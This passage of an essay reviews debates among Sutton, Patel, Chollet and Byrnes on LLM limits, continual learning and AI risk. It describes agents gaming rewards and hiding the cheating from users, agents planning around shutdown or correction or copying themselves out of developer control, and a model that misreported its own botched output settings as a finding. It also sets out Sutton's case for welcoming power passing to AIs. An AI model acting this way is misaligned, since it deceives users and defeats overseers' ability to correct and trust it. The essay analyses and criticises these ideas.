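Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to the interview in October 2025 by questioning whether animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which Karpathy attributed to a brain already set up by evolution rather than to trial and error. He regarded pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a model a usable starting point. This answers Sutton's appeal to nature fairly well, but it does not address his complaint that LLMs stop learning once they are in use, which Karpathy also saw as a real gap.

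### Patel's later views

Patel returned to the argument in a Dwarkesh Podcast monologue in October 2025. He now described imitation as RL with a very short horizon, in which each attempt lasts one token. The model guesses the token, and the real text shows whether the guess was good. The comparison is fair for the feedback, but in ordinary RL an action changes what happens next, while in pre-training the text continues the same way whatever the model guesses. Sutton had made this objection when he denied that prediction was a goal.

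Patel also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but got civilisation to the point where it could develop other energy sources. Even if Sutton is right that human data is limited, LLMs could still be a necessary step. Patel expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

However, he had moved closer to Sutton's view on one point. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described an industry that builds practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He thought this was hard to reconcile with predictions that AGI was close. If labs were about to produce a system that learned as people do, it could learn these skills at work without being trained in them beforehand.

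His forecasts changed a year later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He compared AI research to the kind of mathematics models already excel at, in which a system tries many combinations of known ideas on a well-defined problem. He did not base this forecast on any advance in continual learning. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stood by his view that the models' missing learning abilities "do in fact impair their productivity" and called it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His position seems to be that LLMs can speed up AI research enormously before they can learn a job as a person does. If so, Sutton could be right about what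 LLMs lack but overestimate how much it will hold them back.

### Proofs and office work

In 2025, Sutton told Patel that finding a proof is like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. The mathematical results of 2026 look like a serious problem for Sutton if this distinction is ignored. Patel points out in his essay that models struggled with school competitions in 2024 and have since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Sutton repeated the distinction in the Sequoia interview, where he compared mathematics to Go. A proof-checking program such as Lean determines exactly what follows from each step, just as the rules of Go determine what follows from each move. He said AI still can't learn a model of the world and then plan with it.

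The proofs do weaken Sutton's claim that imitation doesn't give a model a good start. The models behind the leading results began with pre-training on human text, and at least in mathematics, that approach has worked extremely well. Sutton also doubted that Olympiad results showed real generalisation, partly because nobody knows what an LLM's training data contains. Prior exposure to the answers is a much less convincing explanation when the problems are ones no human had solved.

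His statement about learned models was also too sweeping. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves in Atari games and used those predictions to plan. A player of ARC-AGI-3 also has to discover what each action does before planning with it. Javed made the narrower claim that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself. People use abstractions when they plan a journey in terms of flights and taxis, without predicting every second of it. MuZero doesn't refute Javed's claim, because it planned one move at a time.

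Tests of models on ordinary work give Sutton more support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers applied the same standards as they do to employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having seen many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the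 models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees either. Sutton would expect this of systems that haven't learned the job. But the trial didn't compare models that learn continually with models that don't, so it can't show that fixed weights were the cause. Astra's mistake with the output limit looks like poor judgement, which more training before release might fix. In fact, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt.

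### Attempts at continual learning

If LLMs lack lasting learning, the obvious remedy is to keep training them while people use them. Javed explained why this is difficult. When a developer updates a whole network on a single new example, the change can damage what the network had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A second problem is that a network can lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two new kinds of object apart in photographs. In an earlier version of the study, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model would score. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few little-used units of the network with new random ones.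 This restores the variety that a network has when it starts out random and gradually loses in ordinary training. With this change, the network kept learning well through thousands of tasks.

The experiment used networks far smaller than an LLM, and it measured how well they learned each new task, not how much they remembered of the old ones. To address forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the system would learn. A new example would then change the few weights that needed changing and hardly move most of the others. He told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" by combining the two methods, and he hopes to show this within a couple of years.

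Companies have meanwhile found a partial solution for LLMs. Javed gave the examples of Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, a coding model, both made by the programming-tool company Cursor. As he understood it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the model on all of it at once, because a large, varied batch damages existing knowledge less than a single example does. In September 2025 Cursor reported that a version of Tab trained on users' reactions made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

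Tab started from an LLM and learns from the consequences of its own actions, so it supports Patel's side of the argument. Javed accepted that this was continual learning but thought it was inefficient. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data, and can't get a version that learns from that user alone.

### Oak Lab

Oak Lab aims to build agents that learn individually. Sutton now gives LLMs more credit than he did in 2025, calling them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language. He puts language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence and is frustrated that the field treats it as the whole. The figure is informal, since he offered no method for measuring it.

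The founders also seem less opposed to pre-training. Javed said developers can do as much of it as they like, and that the founders' big disagreement with the field is over what happens afterwards. He thinks their algorithms could work for LLMs, but only if developers use them to train a new model from the beginning, because the model has to learn how to learn as well as what to know. This position is closer to the broad scaling claim than anything Sutton said to Patel, although it would still mean replacing today's models.

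They are much less willing to compromise on synthetic data, the computer-generated examples that labs add to human text. Sutton called it "a big mistake", because any world a program generates will be far simpler than the real one. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected that some self-driving cars had learned mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to correct the simulator whenever it didn't match the road. He would rather have agents build their own simulators and correct them from experience. He also asked who would produce the data if every engineer at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. By late 2026 AI could do part of that work. Patel's essay cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This weakens the claim that human labour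 is the bottleneck, but not Sutton's point that a simulation leaves out most of the world.

Oak Lab's long-term aim is to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed said that today's hardware probably couldn't even hold that many parameters in memory on so little power, but he thought it possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported this with a calculation that assumes efficiency doubles every 18 months. At that rate, hardware would be about a hundred times more efficient in ten years but only ten times in five, so the earlier date would depend on much better algorithms. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than LLMs at first, and he thinks large companies with products to sell won't pursue them for that reason. Poor early results from Oak Lab would therefore be little evidence against the approach.

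## What the two men say about AI risk

Sutton expects power and resources to pass from present-day humans to AIs, or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI, and he thinks people should be pleased about it. He calls this change succession. He made this case at the end of his interview with Patel, and two weeks earlier in a speech in Shanghai. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he also said in the speech that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it.

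### Four premises

Patel heard the argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that could impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion. He could have pushed harder.

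Even without a single authority over humanity, governments that disagree about much else have agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so they might also agree on limits to AI. An AI agreement would be harder to keep, because a country that broke it might gain far more. Sutton would also dislike such limits. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's account of his lecture that June, quotes him urging people to "resist the calls for centralised control". He would have little need to urge this if central control were impossible.

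The predictions about research are fairly likely to come true, since Sutton sets no deadline. In Singapore he said superintelligent agents would take several decades. Human-level intelligence is also unlikely to be a natural limit, since programs far surpass the best human players at chess and Go. However, both predictions assume that nobody stops the research, so they depend on the first premise.

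The weakest premise is that power goes to the most intelligent. Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this is barely true among people. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that people differ far less from one another than from chimpanzees, and that no chimpanzee has built a rocket. A large enough advantage in intelligence probably does make it possible to gain power.

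Whether an AI would take that power depends on its goals. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make RL agents safe, points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that working-age adults could kill their pets and retired parents and take their belongings, but they like having them around. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a more hopeful argument from a 2023 panel with Sutton, where Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. His claim is hard to reconcile with the many species that humans have wiped out, usually without meaning to.

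Likely premises don't make the conclusion inevitable. If each of the four has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. The conclusion is also broad enough to cover AIs that look after people, AIs that kill them, and people with enhanced brains. Sutton told Patel that both good and bad outcomes were possible, so even if succession were certain, people would still have a lot to decide.

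### Whether to welcome it

Sutton argues separately that succession would be good, which the four premises do not show. Part of his argument takes the point of view of the universe. He described dust gathering into stars, stars making planets, planets giving rise to life, and life now producing designed beings. People, animals and plants can copy themselves without understanding how they work, he said, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore change it deliberately and quickly. He would like people to think of AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

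This is a poor description of current AI, because training produces networks that nobody fully understands. Sutton's approach might make the problem worse. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton concede that abandoning human data and human ways of thinking "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret".

He also told Patel that he is open to change because humanity's record is far from perfect and the present situation is "pretty bad". He added that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons and little over their own governments. Patel answered that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution. He also did not think that regarding AIs as family settled anything, because the Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation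 of Nazis.

Sutton then questioned whether one species on one planet should have much control over the future. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people want different futures, which leads to conflict. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families. Patel compared AI to a child. Good parents, he said, don't plan for their son to become president, but they do teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still give their children a good education.

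Patel had the stronger argument in this exchange. Sutton had told him earlier that an agent's reward function is arbitrary, so somebody has to choose it. A developer who builds a powerful agent therefore influences the future, whether or not anyone feels entitled to do so.

Sutton accepted that people teach children general principles, and he added that change should be voluntary. That condition is welcome but doesn't fit well with the rest of his view. If succession is inevitable, refusing it makes no difference. Making it voluntary would mean giving billions of people a say in whether and how it happens, which is much more control over the future than he seemed to want them to have.

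He has also suggested how people and powerful AIs might live together. At the 2023 panel he said that some AIs, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be wrong to keep powerful ones as slaves. In Singapore he said people should change the world AIs live in, rather than the AIs themselves, so that they naturally cooperate. Byrnes objects, with good reason, that Europeans who reached the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade but profited more by killing or enslaving the inhabitants and taking their property. Incentives to cooperate protect the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from cooperation than from conquest.

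### When reward and human interests come apart

Sutton warned Patel of one danger, which he described as a danger to AIs. He imagined an AI sending a copy of itself to study Indonesia, for example, and then merging what the copy had learned into its own mind. The new material might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would change the AI or even destroy it. He expected such corruption to become a major concern. It would concern people too, because an AI they had good reason to trust could have different aims after such a merger.

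An agent might also have the wrong aims from the start. Silver and Sutton propose that a user would state a goal and a neural network would combine suitable measurements into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would correct the reward if it encouraged the wrong behaviour.

Suppose the agent gets one point for every thousand steps on the user's fitness tracker and one for every hour of sleep. It also gains 50 points when the user says they are satisfied and loses 50 when they complain. The numbers are invented, but the paint shaker is Byrnes's example.

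| What the agent does | Steps counted | Hours of sleep | Reward without feedback | Reward with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to walk | 8,000 | 7 | 15 | 65 |
| Straps the tracker to a paint shaker, and the user complains | 100,000 | 7 | 107 | 57 |
| Does the same, but the user never finds out and is satisfied | 100,000 | 7 | 107 | 157 |

Without feedback, the agent does best by cheating. With feedback, it does better by encouraging the user honestly than by cheating and getting caught, which is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind. But an agent clever enough to hide its cheating does best. Byrnes adds nastier possibilities, such as drugging the user to make them sleep more, or using force to get good feedback.

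Developers already deal with simple cases of this, which researchers call specification gaming. In one boat-racing game, an agent scored points by going round in circles while on fire. Its developers could switch it off, change the reward and try again. Silver and Sutton expect correction to work for powerful agents too. They say that if an agent were making too many paperclips, its reward could be changed in response to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes thinks correction will fail once an agent can foresee that people may switch it off or edit it, because it will then plan around them as it would around any other obstacle.

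Even a perfect reward might not be enough. The kind of agent Sutton wants chooses between plans using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward. In an unfamiliar situation that estimate can be wrong, and the real reward corrects it only after the agent has acted. If the plan was to copy itself out of the developer's control, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, and so never let its reward change their minds.

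Silver and Sutton admit that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their method offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and stop. Real-world experiments take time, which might slow AI's self-improvement. This last argument is reasonable for drug trials but much weaker for software and mathematics, where an agent can test its work on a computer.

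Byrnes thinks LLMs are safer than these agents in one important way, because an LLM trained to imitate people picks up some of their decency along with their knowledge. An RL agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream but gains no reason to respect the queue. Byrnes concludes that if such an agent seemed kind, it would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone had invented a much better reward function.

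That is too confident, because some human habits might survive the later training if developers build these agents on top of LLMs, as Patel expects. But Byrnes's criticism doesn't require near-certainty. Silver and Sutton don't explain how their proposed way to correct bad rewards would work on an agent that had a reason to avoid correction.

Byrnes suspects that Sutton neglects this problem because he sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship. Sutton denies that he is arguing for human extinction, and Byrnes believes him. Byrnes prefers a third option, finding out how to make such agents care about people. He thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found it yet.

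### Chollet on runaway self-improvement

Chollet and Patel did not discuss AI risk in June 2024. They came closest when Chollet complained that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by leading the field away from open research, a delay he evidently saw as a loss.

Chollet had already argued against one of the best-known risk scenarios in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which at first had "Impossibility" in its title. In this scenario, an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad, a philosopher, lists David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have defended the idea.

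Chollet's essay, which MIRI quotes at length, gives several reasons for doubt. He argues that intelligence is always specialised and that no method beats chance across all possible problems. He also argues that a mind depends on its body, surroundings and culture, so a better brain alone achieves little. Finally, he says that civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, yet science progresses at a roughly steady rate because every advance runs into new bottlenecks.

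The point about all possible problems is the weakest, because it relies on a theorem that gives worlds of pure noise the same weight as worlds with patterns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay. Yudkowsky used the example of a biased coin to show that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns. A simple rule that adjusts its estimate after each toss will soon predict a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time almost as well as a rule designed for that coin. It will also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, which the specialised rule cannot do.

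Chollet seems to have changed his mind about whether general intelligence exists. In 2017 he wrote that there was "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", but in 2024 he told Patel that humans have general intelligence and LLMs don't.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is better. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still had to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments. He guessed that they might make progress only 50 times as fast, which would still mean doing ten years' work in about ten weeks. Both men accept that bottlenecks slow progress but disagree about how much, and Chollet's essay doesn't show that they slow it enough to make AI safe.

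Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research shows that AI already helps to improve AI, as Chollet expected. But he also predicted that superhuman AIs would take centuries to develop, and would be no more able than a single human to build something greater than themselves. Recent progress suggests that superhuman AI will arrive much sooner than he predicted, although it has not yet produced the intelligence explosion he argued against.

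### From doubts about LLMs to doubts about risk

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, took Chollet's interview as a reason to worry less about AI. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a post on the movement's forum, agrees with him on most points. Its author doubted that AGI was near, and therefore that AI was an overwhelmingly important threat to human survival, and thought economic disruption more likely than catastrophe.

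Chollet's argument is less reassuring than this. When Patel asked whether systems that rely on memory could automate most jobs, he answered "potentially", provided the work didn't change much. The forum post accepts this and adds that AI could transform society without becoming general. A government or company could misuse such systems, or replace most of its staff with them, even if the systems failed every test of general intelligence that Chollet devised.

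Sutton and Byrnes both doubt LLMs but still expect superintelligence, and Byrnes thinks the danger will be greater because the new systems will not be LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that today's safety methods may not carry over to these systems. Developers can tell an LLM in ordinary language how to behave, but they have to write an RL agent's reward function in code. He also doubts that using AIs to help supervise other AIs would work for the new systems. Lifelong learning, which Sutton regards as essential, adds a further difficulty. An agent that keeps learning could pass every test before release and change afterwards, whereas developers can know that an LLM's weights will stay the same.

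If Chollet and Sutton are right that LLMs are a dead end, superintelligence may take longer to arrive, giving researchers more time to prepare. How much the extra time helps depends on what they work on. In April 2025, Byrnes estimated that more than 90 per cent of AGI safety researchers were concentrating on LLMs.
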